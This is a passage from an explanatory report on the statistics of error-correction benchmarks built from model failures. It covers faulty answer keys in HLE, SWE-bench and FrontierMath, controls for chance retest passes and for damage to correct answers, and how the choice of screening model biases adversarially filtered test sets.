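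A failure screen keeps the tasks a model fails, so it collects tasks whose overly strict tests reject correct solutions. Weak tests accept wrong solutions, so the screen removes many tasks that have them before anyone checks those tasks. A task with weak tests can still get through if the model's first attempt is poor enough to fail them. A remedy that turns that attempt into a half-finished solution will then count as a success.

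### FrontierMath

FrontierMath, a benchmark whose hardest tier was recently mastered by models, had the largest revision to its estimated error rate. Expert mathematicians reviewed each problem when Epoch AI built the set. Second reviews of a random subsample then found errors in about 1 in 20 problems. Epoch AI described this rate as comparable to those of other major benchmarks such as ImageNet.

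In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that a new AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, it released a second version on 12 June that addressed errors in 42% of problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). Epoch AI corrected 123 problems and removed five in the three lower tiers, and corrected 12 and removed seven in Tier 4, for a total of 147 of the original 350. Scores rose while rankings stayed broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

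The 42% may include minor faults, but the May figure covered only fatal errors and was still more than six times the original estimate. The earlier reviewers had a much harder job. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve, and the hardest take days, so a reviewer who doesn't redo the whole calculation can easily accept a wrong answer. Once models could solve many of the problems, reviewers could compare the models' answers with the answer key.

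### Rates with different denominators

The published percentages describe very different groups of questions.

| Benchmark | Questions judged | Faulty, of those judged | Faulty, of the whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE, chemistry and biology | 321 text-only questions | about 29% | unknown |
| HLE, physics | 99 multi-step questions | 16% | unknown |
| HLE, all subjects | all 2,500 | 46% repaired, 28% undecided | the same |
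| SWE-bench Verified | 138 that o3 did not solve reliably | 59.4% | at least 16.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 286 that a filter flagged | 70% or 87% | 27.4% or 34.1% |
| FrontierMath | all 350 | 42% | 42% |

The 59.4% for SWE-bench Verified isn't comparable with the 27.4% or 34.1% for SWE-bench Pro, because it covers only tasks that a strong model had trouble with, while the SWE-bench Pro figures cover the whole benchmark. The known share of defective tasks in the whole of SWE-bench Verified is lower, at 16.4%, although that figure is a minimum. The 70% and 87% aren't comparable with the 59.4% either, because the filter selected tasks that showed signs of defects, whereas the 138 tasks were ones that o3 had failed.

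The rate among failures, which matters most for an error-correction test, applies only to the model used for screening and could be different for another model. HLE's builders had already screened every question against older models, so its overall rate is already a rate among those models' failures. It rises again when a builder selects the failures of a newer model.

The auditors also defined faults differently. FutureHouse counted answers that conflict with published research, Zhai and colleagues counted anything they had to repair, and OpenAI counted tests that were too lenient or too strict. Still, every audit found faults in a substantial share of the questions, even though experts had written or reviewed them.

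### Why hard questions are expensive to key

Checking the answer key for a hard question can take as much work as answering the question, and few people can do it. SWE-bench Verified went through about 5,100 expert reviews before its release, and the audit of 138 tasks took at least 828 more.

Experts also disagree with each other, even about ordinary language. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) revised a benchmark in which a model reads a sentence and chooses the dictionary sense of one of its words. The best models now score about 95% on this task. The researchers used models to flag suspicious labels, which three professional lexicographers then reviewed independently. A label changed only if at least two lexicographers agreed. In the end, 211 items received new labels and 56 were removed.

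The lexicographers' agreement on these hard items was 0.537 by Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Both their agreement and the models' accuracy rose when the researchers merged closely related senses. Much of the disagreement therefore came from dictionary distinctions that even lexicographers cannot apply consistently, so further expert review would not produce a reliable answer key for those items.

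Tests of error-finding need a more detailed answer key that shows where each solution goes wrong. In a trial by Yeadon and colleagues, six annotators judged 18 worked physics solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was correct, but only 43% of the time on which step contained the first error.

Some questions have answers that nobody can yet confirm. Zhai and colleagues attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where they thought experts could settle what was correct. Reviewers could not decide whether the answers were right for most of the engineering and humanities items that failed the first check. Dropping such questions makes the answer key more accurate, but the test then mainly covers fields where answers are easy to prove.

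### How auditors look for bad keys

Expert panels remain the standard, but a panel that reads only the question and the answer key can miss many errors, as FrontierMath's first reviews did. Model attempts help by showing reviewers a specific alternative answer. OpenAI notes that models can now inspect tests and failed attempts at a depth that was previously too costly.

However, a model can be a poor judge of an answer key it has already seen. Yeadon and colleagues had seven models check 50 physics solutions that contained no errors. The rate at which the models called these solutions faulty was 58 percentage points higher when the prompt presented a wrong answer as known to be correct than when it presented the right one. In 83% of the additional false alarms, the model blamed a step in the middle of the reasoning. A model that audits keys should therefore work out its own answer first.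 OpenAI took a similar precaution with its engineers, who formed a judgement before they saw the automated analysis.

Item response theory offers a way to find suspicious keys from scores alone. Psychologists developed it to analyse exams taken by people. It compares the results on each question with the overall ability of those who answered it. Stronger models should do better on a sound question, so if they do worse than weaker ones, the key may be wrong. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, applied this to 114 models and about 21,000 questions from seven benchmarks. Their formula for the chance that a model's answer matches the key is

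*P* = *l* + (*u* − *l*) / (1 + exp(−*k*(*m* − *b*)))

Here *m* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *k* sets how sharply the chance changes with ability. The chance approaches *l* for very weak models and *u* for very strong ones. Land and Bikel fit the curve to each question twice, once with *u* = 1 and once with *u* = 0. They flag the question if the curve with *u* = 0 fits the answers better, because agreement with the key then falls as ability rises.

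The audit flagged 874 questions, of which 81% had a wrong key or no clear answer, compared with 3% of the rest. Among the 200 most suspicious, excluding questions without a clear answer, 95% had wrong keys. A much simpler method, counting how many of the ten best models disagree with the key, reached 91.5% on the same measure, so this disagreement provides most of the signal for finding wrong keys.

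Those figures are not a fully independent check on the method, because GPT-5.4 decided which keys were wrong by combining the opinions of several strong models. If the strong models share a mistake, the method will flag a correct key and GPT-5.4 will probably confirm the flag. Land and Bikel also assumed that every key in GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, was correct, because judging the keys takes expertise in the field. They therefore did not measure the method's accuracy on expert questions like these, where benchmark builders need it most.

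It also needs a lot of data. A public table of HLE results from the Stanford AIMS Lab covers 19 models and 1,792 questions, but 61% of its cells are empty. That leaves about seven results per question, far too few to estimate four values reliably. The scores also cannot show whether stronger models do worse on a question that every model fails, and a strict failure screen selects only such questions.

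Land and Bikel acknowledge that a question the best models keep failing may have a wrong answer key, be ambiguous or be too hard for them. Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) faced this uncertainty in *APIFlow-Bench*, a benchmark of long software workflows. All 19 models failed the same 18 of its 226 multi-step tasks in all five attempts. The tasks were possible, because the builders' own solution to each one passed the grading program. But those solutions might have met requirements missing from the instructions. Wan and colleagues left the cause open and reported results with and without the 18 tasks.

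Models can agree on a wrong answer, so their agreement is not a reliable substitute for an expert. In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 436 atmospheric science calculations from textbooks and tested models in 16 configurations, three times each. On a problem about effective gravity, the pull of gravity after allowing for the Earth's rotation, 27 of the 48 runs returned the same wrong value. On another, about the density of water vapour, 21 runs left out the same factor. At most nine runs were correct on each problem.

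A majority vote would have replaced the correct answer about gravity with the wrong one. Models often learn from similar text and use the same familiar method, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent experts. Ran and colleagues therefore used the textbook's printed answer where there was one and required three models from different developers to agree on the other problems. An expert also reworked the calculation for every problem.

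They also audited another atmospheric science benchmark, using two models to look for defects and two more to solve the problems without seeing the answer keys. They judged 19 of its 67 problem templates defective. Removing these raised models' accuracy by 6 to 18 points when they had to calculate the answer, but by only 2 to 6 points when they chose from four options. The models had agreed with more of the bad keys when given options, so an audit of their failures would miss those keys.

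A mismatch between models' answers and the answer key is a good reason to have an expert review the question, but it does not justify changing the key.

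## What a test made only of failures cannot show

Even if every answer key is right, a set of failures can make a remedy look better than it is. The model may have failed some questions by chance, and it would pass those on another try without the remedy. The remedy may also make the model fail questions it used to get right, which the test cannot show because it leaves those questions out.

### Failures that pass on a second try

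Models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same question can get a wrong answer in one run and a right one in the next. Let *p* be the chance that the model answers a particular question correctly. If attempts are independent, the model fails the question *k* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, and fails *k* times and then passes with probability *p*(1 − *p*)ᵏ. Averaging both over the pool, written *E*[ ], and dividing gives the share of survivors that pass a retest with no remedy at all:

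retest pass rate = *E*[*p*(1 − *p*)ᵏ] / *E*[(1 − *p*)ᵏ]

Take a pool of 1,000 questions, of which the model always passes 800, passes 100 half the time and never passes 100.

| Failures required | Survivors | Survivors that pass a retest | Retest pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 25 | 17% |
| 2 | 125 | 12.5 | 10% |
| 4 | about 106 | about 3 | 3% |

If items were selected after a single failure, a remedy with no effect would score 17%. A remedy that fixed 20 of the 100 persistent failures and did nothing for the others would score 30%, but more than half of its successes would be due to chance.

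The problem would be much worse if a model had the same 94% chance of answering every question correctly, because it would then pass about 94% of its failed questions on a retest. Real models fail some questions repeatedly, so the share is lower, but a benchmark builder has to measure how often this happens.

### Why removing randomness is not enough

A tester can remove the randomness by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the model always pick the most probable token. The same prompt should then give the same answer each time. Huang and colleagues did this in HalluEditBench, so the untreated model should score 0% when retested on the original questions.

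But the failure may depend on the wording, since the unedited models scored above zero on other forms of the same questions. Some of the correct answers could be guesses, since some questions were yes-or-no and others were multiple choice with four options. The rephrased questions are better evidence because they required the model to produce the name. A model that gives the right name for one wording and the wrong name for another does not simply lack the fact.

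The formula still applies if *p* stands for the share of wordings of a question that the model answers correctly. A remedy that adds text to the prompt, such as an instruction to check the answer, also changes the wording, so the added text may turn some wrong answers into right ones regardless of its content.

### How persistent real failures are

In *MortarBench*, Toles, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured persistence on questions that mortgage loan officers ask about an applicant's bank statements and loan application. For each question and intended answer, they generated two sets of fictitious documents, so each model was tested on the same question twice with different details. They ran three trials at a temperature of 1, except for GPT-5.5, where users can't set the temperature. The last column is a ratio, and the other figures are percentages.

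| Model | Error rate | Fails version 2 after failing version 1 | Fails version 2 after passing version 1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.0 | 61.3 | 10.9 | 5.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.9 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 10.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23.2 | 67.2 | 9.9 | 6.8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.5 | 73.5 | 17.3 | 4.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48.6 | 86.1 | 13.1 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 53.5 | 84.8 | 17.6 | 4.8 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 67.7 | 86.4 | 28.6 | 3.0 |

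If errors were random and equally likely on every question, the ratio would be 1. A high ratio shows that errors concentrate on particular questions, but not that the model fails those questions every time. Gemini's numbers would be the same if it had a 76% chance of failing on each attempt at 30% of the questions and never failed the rest. The figures therefore don't establish Toles and colleagues' conclusion that the overwhelming majority of errors come from false beliefs and not from chance.

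The share of first failures that disappear on the second version is more useful to a test builder. It is 24% for Gemini and 39% for DeepSeek. It ranges from 24 to 39% among the three most accurate models and from 14 to 27% among the other four, so the better models' failures tend to be less persistent on this benchmark. However, the second version is not an exact retest, because its documents may be easier or harder.

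Persistent failures are not always valid, because a badly worded question would also produce errors on both versions. Toles and colleagues read 36 of Gemini's errors on questions that ask for a list of transactions, and expected more specific prompts to help with the types of error behind 14 of them.

### What repeated failure costs

Requiring more failures per question removes more of the chance failures but also raises the share of questions with wrong keys, as it did on ImageNet. In the earlier example, suppose 20 of the 100 questions the model never passes have wrong keys. Those 20 would make up 13% of the questions kept after one failure and 19% of those kept after four.

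The increase is larger for a model with fewer persistent mistakes. If the model always fails only 40 questions, including the same 20 with wrong keys, the share of test questions with wrong keys rises from 22% after one failure to 43% after four. The retest pass rate falls from 28% to 7%, so requiring more failures leaves fewer questions that the model failed by chance but a larger share with wrong keys.

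Keeping only the questions a model fails repeatedly also removes real mistakes. A model that answers a question wrong half the time still misleads its users that often, and these may be the mistakes that a second look is most likely to fix. It is often better to keep questions after one or two failures, verify the answer keys, and measure separately how often the model passes by chance.

### Damage to correct answers

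A fix that reverses every answer to yes-or-no questions would score 100% on a set of failures. In ordinary use, it would lower a model's accuracy from 90% to 10%.

Let *a* be the model's accuracy before the remedy, *r* the share of wrong answers that the remedy corrects, and *h* the share of right answers that it breaks. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − *a*)*r* − *ah*

A test made only of failures measures *r* but not *h*. Reitich (2026) points out in *Correction and Corruption* how fast the balance between them shifts as accuracy rises. A remedy breaks even when *r* is *a*/(1 − *a*) times as large as *h*. Because *r* cannot exceed 100%, any remedy can make up for only a limited amount of damage.

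| Accuracy before the remedy | Required ratio of *r* to *h* | Highest *h* that perfect correction could offset |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 3 | 33% |
| 90% | 9 | 11% |
| 95% | 19 | 5.3% |
| 99% | 99 | 1.0% |

The better the model, the more questions a failures-only test leaves out. In one of Reitich's experiments, Llama 3.2 answered 500 arithmetic problems alone and then again with a worked solution from another model, Mistral. With the added solution, Llama corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers, so a test built from those failures would show a 40% success rate. But it also changed 114 of its 419 right answers to wrong ones, and its overall accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%.

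### A verifier that failed its control

*Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation* (Chanhnourack, 2026) reports a case from product development in which a system that answers questions about a user's past conversations already got about 95% of 500 benchmark questions right. Chanhnourack added a verifier that had to either cite evidence for each draft answer or revise it. The verifier fixed 3 of 12 wrong answers that looked correctable.

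On a control set with 58 correct drafts, the verifier revised 19 and made 11 of those wrong. Chanhnourack had ruled out in advance any remedy that broke a control answer, so the verifier could not go into the system. At those rates, it would have fixed about 6 answers across the whole benchmark and broken about 90. The control set is small, but even the low end of the 95% interval for the damage rate, about 11%, is twice what perfect correction could have offset.

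Another change passed the same control but made the system worse. With a higher reasoning setting, Grok 4.6 recovered 9 of 25 earlier failures and broke none of the 60 control answers. But in two full runs it scored 461 and 465, compared with 476 and 474 at the ordinary setting, and only 4 of the 9 recoveries held. Chanhnourack estimates that the higher setting broke about 3.4% of correct answers. At that rate, a control of 60 answers has a 13% chance of showing no damage.

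Some of the changes came from the scoring. In the first full run, the language model used as a judge changed its verdict on 4 of the 20 newly lost questions, although the final answers were the same as before. The higher setting also came with different software and access to tools, which could account for some of the loss. The audit has one author, who was testing his own product on the questions used to develop it, so the audit's rates may not apply to other systems.

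### Correction guided by the true answers

Research on self-correction had the same problem. Several papers had reported that language models reasoned better after reviewing their own answers. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023; not the HalluEditBench team) found that some of these gains depended on the answer key. The experimenters had used the key to stop the revisions once an answer was correct, so the model revised only wrong answers and could not change a right answer to a wrong one.

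They compared this procedure with one in which the model decided for itself whether to keep its answer. GSM8K is a set of grade-school math problems, and CommonSenseQA is a multiple-choice test. The figures are accuracy percentages.

| Model and test | First answer | Guided by the key | Unaided, one round | Unaided, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
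| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |

With the answer key, GPT-3.5 corrected 57% of its CommonSenseQA failures in at most two rounds. Each question has five options, so a model that guessed among the options not yet rejected would correct 50% in two rounds. Most of the corrections could therefore have come from elimination.

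Reitich turns GPT-4's GSM8K percentages back into counts. The model started with 191 right answers out of 200. With the answer key to guide it, it reached 195, so it must have corrected four of its nine mistakes without making any right answers wrong. Without the key, it fell to 183 after one round of revision, so it made 8 to 17 right answers wrong and corrected 0 to 9 mistakes. These ranges can't be narrowed from the published totals, which don't show which answers changed.

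### Findings from 2025 and 2026

Those results are from old models, and the blanket conclusion in the paper's title no longer fits the evidence. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 gain consistently from repeated refinement, although the gains shrink with further rounds.

Other work still finds that self-correction does substantial damage. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models that checked themselves repeatedly got worse at recognising their correct answers, and the share of right answers they broke was larger than the share of wrong answers they fixed. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) found that the effect depended on the answer format. Open-ended answers improved in the first few rounds, after which harmful changes became more frequent. On multiple-choice questions, models rarely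 overturned their wrong answers.

*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) has the broadest coverage, with 29 open-weight models and 82 combinations of model and task. One round of unaided revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, in 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and in 9 of 26 on a test of causal reasoning. A separate comparison on BoolQ found that all five revision prompts tested lowered average accuracy, and that prompts that pushed the model harder to change its answer changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

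Two of Zhang's cases would look identical on a failures-only test:

| | Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K | Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers corrected | 381 of 1,089 (35.0%) | 122 of 349 (35.0%) |
| Right answers broken | 44 of 230 (19.1%) | 159 of 2,921 (5.4%) |
| Change in accuracy | +25.5 points | −1.1 points |

The 70B model changed a much smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones, but still lost accuracy because it started with many more right answers. The 8B model's gain is somewhat suspect, because its first answers were right only 17% of the time on problems of which GPT-3.5 had solved 76% in 2023. The second round may have partly made up for a poor first attempt, the flaw Kamoi and colleagues warned about. Zhang also rechecked only two of the 82 combinations against question-level records.

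*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) suggests that stronger models make "deeper" errors that resist self-correction. If that is right, better models have fewer mistakes to fix, fix a smaller share of them, and have more correct answers that they could change to wrong ones.

### Three controls

In an untreated retest, the tester asks the failed questions again without the remedy and subtracts that pass rate from the remedy's score. In the example with 150 failures, the untreated pass rate is about 17%, so a remedy that scores 30% has a real effect of about 13 points. At a temperature of zero, the tester has to reword the questions for the retest. If the remedy adds an instruction to the prompt, the retest should include a neutral instruction of similar length.

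Self-correction uses several model calls, and several plain attempts might do just as well, so it needs to be compared with plain retries that use the same amount of computing. Huang and colleagues tested a method in which three copies of GPT-3.5 debate their answers. Using nine responses, it scored 83.0% on GSM8K, compared with 76.7% for a single answer, but a majority vote over nine independent answers scored 88.2%. The retries must also follow the same stopping rule as the method being tested. If the answer key decides when to stop, three plain retries would appear to correct about 44 of the 150 failures in the example, or 29%.

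To find out whether a remedy damages correct answers, the tester applies it to a matched sample of questions the model got right and counts how many the model then gets wrong. These questions should resemble the failures in subject, format and difficulty. Otherwise, the remedy may seem to spare correct answers only because the questions were easy. Predicting the effect in ordinary use also requires a random sample of correct answers, since damage rates can differ between easy and hard questions. Locality scores in knowledge editing are a partial version of this control, although HalluEditBench computes them without checking whether the unrelated answers were correct to begin with.

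Correct answers must also be retested without the treatment. In the example, 850 questions pass the first attempt, and 25 of them would fail the second by chance, the same as the number of failures that recover. Reitich made a similar comparison on 357 Python programs that had passed their tests. Asking a model to revise them broke 28, and adding material from another model to the request broke 100, so the extra material accounts for 72 of the broken programs.

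The sample of correct answers also has to be large enough to reveal damage. If a remedy breaks a share *h* of correct answers, a sample of *n* will include no broken ones with probability (1 − *h*)ⁿ. To keep that probability below 5%, a tester needs about 87 correct answers when the damage rate is 3.4%, and about 300 when it is 1%. For a model with 99% accuracy, even a remedy that fixed every error could offset a damage rate of only about 1%. Unlike failures, correct answers are easy to collect from such a model.

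## How the choice of screening model shapes the test

The controls described above make a test fair for one model. But a tester often tries a remedy on several models, or uses a set that someone else screened years earlier. The result then also depends on which model's failures the builder collected.

### Filtering out predictable questions

Builders first screened questions with models to remove shortcuts. In SNLI, a language dataset, each item has two sentences, and a model must decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) trained the model RoBERTa on the second sentences alone. It got 72.0% right, compared with 33% for guessing. It couldn't compare the two sentences, so it must have learned the habits of the people who wrote them, which might include using negations mostly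 in contradictions.

Adversarial filtering uses a model to find and remove such items. AFLite, an algorithm that *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced, works like this:

1. Fine-tune the screening model on a small part of the dataset, then discard that part. For *WinoGrande* it was 6,000 of 53,000 items.
2. Run the model on the other items and save its representation of each one, a list of numbers that summarises the text.
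3. Split the items at random into two groups. Train a weak classifier, usually a linear one, to predict answers from the representations in one group, then let it predict the answers in the other.
4. Repeat with many random splits.
5. Score each item's predictability: the number of correct predictions divided by all the predictions made while the item was held out of training.
6. Remove the highest-scoring items, up to a fixed number per round, if they reach a threshold such as 0.75.
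7. Go back to step 3 with the remaining items. Stop when a round finds too few predictable items or the dataset reaches its minimum size.

Suppose AFLite holds out an item in 40 of 64 splits. It removes the item if the classifiers get it right 34 times, a score of 0.85, but keeps it if they get it right 28 times, a score of 0.70. AFLite is therefore looser than a failure screen, because it can keep items that even weak classifiers usually get right.

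The case for this kind of filtering is fairly good. After Le Bras and colleagues filtered SNLI with RoBERTa, the accuracy of a model that saw only the second sentence fell from 72.0% to 48.5%, so the filtering had removed many of the shortcuts. They also trained models on a filtered third of SNLI and tested them on HANS, a separate dataset for detecting reliance on overlapping words. Accuracy on its three kinds of misleading example rose from 88.4% to 94.1%, from 28.2% to 46.3% and from 21.7% to 38.5%, while training on a random third of SNLI gave worse results than training on the full dataset. On other outside tests, the gains were small or absent.

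Filtering also gave a nearly exhausted benchmark room to measure progress again. RoBERTa had overtaken people on SNLI, and after filtering it was well behind them. How far behind depends on the screening model (figures in per cent):

| Screening model | RoBERTa's accuracy | Human accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6 | 88.1 |
| ESIM with GloVe (oldest) | 78.9 | 82.3 |
| BERT | 71.4 | 80.3 |
| RoBERTa | 62.6 | 77.8 |

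People outscore RoBERTa by 3 points on one version of the benchmark and by 15 on the version that RoBERTa was used to filter. Human accuracy also fell on the RoBERTa-filtered version, and Le Bras and colleagues concede that the filter may remove items that are easy for legitimate reasons.

### Eighteen screening models compared

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) published the founding study of this problem, *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They filtered the evaluation items of four datasets with each of 18 screening models in turn, ranging from about 45 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The datasets were SNLI, the similar MNLI, and two multiple-choice tests of common sense, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA. They trained the weak classifiers used for filtering only on separate training items. They then fine-tuned all 18 models afresh and tested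 each one on every filtered version.

In most cases the first round removed more than half of the items, and stronger screening models tended to remove more. On Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, fewer items remained after all rounds as the screening model got stronger. On MNLI and SNLI, the number remaining didn't follow the model's strength, except for the weakest model.

The kind of item that survived did change. Five people had labelled each MNLI and SNLI item, and the table shows their average percentage agreement on the surviving items.

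| Screening model | Its accuracy on all of MNLI | Agreement, MNLI survivors | Agreement, SNLI survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 88.5 | 88.1 |
| MiniBERTa-S-1M | 60.2 | 87.2 | 85.8 |
| BERT-Base | 82.7 | 81.3 | 79.2 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 89.6 | 75.4 | 75.0 |
| DeBERTa-RTD-Large | 90.8 | 73.2 | 73.2 |

Both datasets include only items on which at least three of the five people agreed, so agreement can't go below 60%. Screening with the strongest model lowered agreement on MNLI more than halfway to that minimum. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the disputed items were hard, ambiguous or mislabelled.

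This also weakens part of the case for filtering. The human accuracy that Le Bras and colleagues report for SNLI comes from the same five labels, and on the unfiltered set it equals the other study's agreement figure, 88.1%. After filtering with RoBERTa, they report human accuracy of 77.8%, and the other study reports agreement of 75.0%. These look like nearly the same measurement, but Le Bras and colleagues present it as proof that people still do well, while the other study presents it as a warning about the labels.

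The model rankings were also unstable. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI set, but none scored above 45% on the version that the strongest model had filtered. Scores on the filtered version fell within a range of about 10 points just above chance, so a few items can change the ranking. On the two common-sense tests, stronger models still tended to score higher.

When a model took the version of the test it had filtered, it nearly always dropped several places in the ranking, and it never rose. This bias is unfair if the test is meant to rank models. It does no harm in an error-correction test on a single model, because that test compares remedies rather than models. It becomes a problem when a second model is given the same questions.

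These are small models from 2021 or earlier, and most of them choose among labels instead of writing answers. Newer evidence is less direct. *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025) describes a pipeline in which language models build tests of whether code is secure. Its developers made 40 more scenarios with an entirely different set of models, and the tested models ranked almost identically on both versions (a rank correlation above 0.9). They found no systematic bias for or against the models that built the tests. But nobody selected tasks because a particular model had failed them, so the result doesn't contradict the 2021 finding.

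### Writing questions until a model fails

A builder can also pay people to write new items that a model gets wrong, instead of filtering existing ones. In Adversarial NLI, writers saw immediately whether the model had got their item wrong, and they had an incentive to make it fail. Phang and colleagues describe three rounds of collection, the first against BERT-Large and the other two against RoBERTa-Large. Before each round, the builders retrained the model on everything collected so far, including the items that had fooled the previous model. Dynabench later made the method into a platform for continuous data collection.

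AFLite can only select from a dataset's existing items, while human writers can search for a model's weaknesses. Even so, the penalty for the screening model seems to be similar. On the second and third rounds of Adversarial NLI, most models that Phang and colleagues tested scored at chance, but RoBERTa-Large, a screening model, scored markedly below it. Difficulty alone can't explain that, because guessing would produce a score near chance. The evidence is thin, since only two of the models they tested had been used for screening in this way.

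OpenAI used a milder rule for SimpleQA, according to *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. Annotators wrote a question, looked at four answers from OpenAI models, and kept the question if at least one was wrong, not counting cases where the model declined to answer. At first all four answers came from versions of GPT-4. Late in the process OpenAI took one of the four from GPT-3.5 instead, which also fails on easier questions, so that the set could measure smaller models too. A second annotator answered each question without seeing the first annotator's answer, and OpenAI dropped the question if the two disagreed. OpenAI then had a third annotator answer a sample of 1,000 questions and estimated that about 3% of the questions in the set were faulty.

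OpenAI used Claude to check that the questions were also hard for models other than its own. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% right and GPT-4o got 38.2%, so the set was hard for both. But Claude declined to answer 35% of the questions, and it was right on 44.5% of those it did answer, compared with 38.0% for GPT-4o. OpenAI's models may therefore still have been at a disadvantage. Testing both companies' models on the questions that the annotators threw away would show whether they were.

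A screen can also become impossible to repeat because the screening model is no longer available. TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. Its creators discarded candidate questions that a version of GPT-3 answered correctly, then wrote more questions without that filter. *Benchmark Inflation* (2024) reports that GPT-3 models do significantly better on the unfiltered part. The paper's researchers wanted to build a fresh copy of the whole benchmark, but they left out the filtered part because they could no longer get the GPT-3 version used for filtering.

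### Three ways to test a remedy on several models

Suppose an older model fails 200 questions in a pool of 1,000 and a newer model fails 100. They have 60 failures in common, so only the older model fails another 140 and only the newer model fails another 40. A remedy applied to either model fixes half of the shared failures and 80% of that model's other failures, and causes no new ones. The tester could test each model on its own failures, test both on the older model's failures, or test both on only the questions that both fail. The table gives the share of correct answers before and after the remedy.

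| Test set | Questions | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each model's own failures | 200 and 100 | 0% → 71% | 0% → 62% |
| The older model's failures | 200 | 0% → 71% | 70% → 85% |
| Failures of both models | 60 | 0% → 50% | 0% → 50% |

HalluEditBench tests each model on the questions that model got wrong. The test includes every mistake the model made, every model starts with a score of zero, and the tester can compare remedies on the same model. Scores can't be compared between models, because each model's set has a different mix of failures. In the example of common and rare facts, shared failures make up 60% of the newer model's set and 30% of the older one's.

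With a fixed set built from an older model's errors, the builder verifies the answer keys once, everyone gets the same questions, and results from different years are comparable. Humanity's Last Exam, which was screened against the models of its time, is such a set for any later model. But the newer model in the example scores 70% before the remedy, so its 85% afterward mostly reflects questions it could already answer. The remedy fixed 30 of the 60 questions the newer model got wrong, and the set leaves out the 40 mistakes that only the newer model makes. The set does include 140 questions that the newer model answered correctly before the remedy, so it can reveal some of the damage the remedy might do.

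A test can use only the questions that all the models fail, as *The Mirage of Model Editing* did for its 1,000 sequential edits. The older and newer models then face the same questions and both start at zero, so their scores are directly comparable. But this discards 140 of the older model's failures and 40 of the newer one's, and the resulting score of 50% understates how well the remedy works on either model.

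Wrong answer keys do the most harm to the set of questions that both models fail, because they make up a larger share of it. If 20 of the 60 shared failures come from wrong keys, those 20 are 10% of the older model's failures, 20% of the newer model's and 33% of the shared ones. Requiring a third model to fail as well would probably raise the 33% further, as adding classifiers did on ImageNet.

### How far models share their mistakes

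How much these designs differ in practice depends on the overlap between models' failures. Accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right, so researchers correct for chance. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure called error consistency:

*k* = (*c*ₒ − *c*ₑ) / (1 − *c*ₑ)

Here *c*ₒ is the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong. *c*ₑ is the share expected if their errors were independent: *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂) for accuracies *a*₁ and *a*₂. In the example above, *c*ₒ is 82% and *c*ₑ is 74%, so *k* is 0.31. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to account for which wrong answer each model favours and how strongly. They compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and found that the more capable models made more similar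 mistakes.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one leaderboard, the models agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On another, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Pairs of more accurate models agreed more often, even across companies and model designs. These figures don't measure how many questions both models fail, which determines the size of a shared set.

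Two studies from 2026 come closer to that. *FinGREAT* (Mehra, Routledge and colleagues, 2026) had 44 models match 483 passages from company reports to accounting relationships, with reasoning turned off or at its lowest setting. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the best score, with 35 errors each. They shared 27 of these errors, compared with the two or three expected if their errors were independent, so *k* is 0.75. For this pair, the three designs hardly differ. A set built from Claude's 35 failures would include 27 of GPT-6 Astra's, so GPT-6 Astra would start at 23% correct. A set built from the failures common to both would leave out only 8 from each model.

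A shared set can still shrink to almost nothing if the group of models is large. There were only two passages that all 44 models got wrong. One of the models had an accuracy of just 8.9%, but even a model that weak gets some of the hard passages right by luck.

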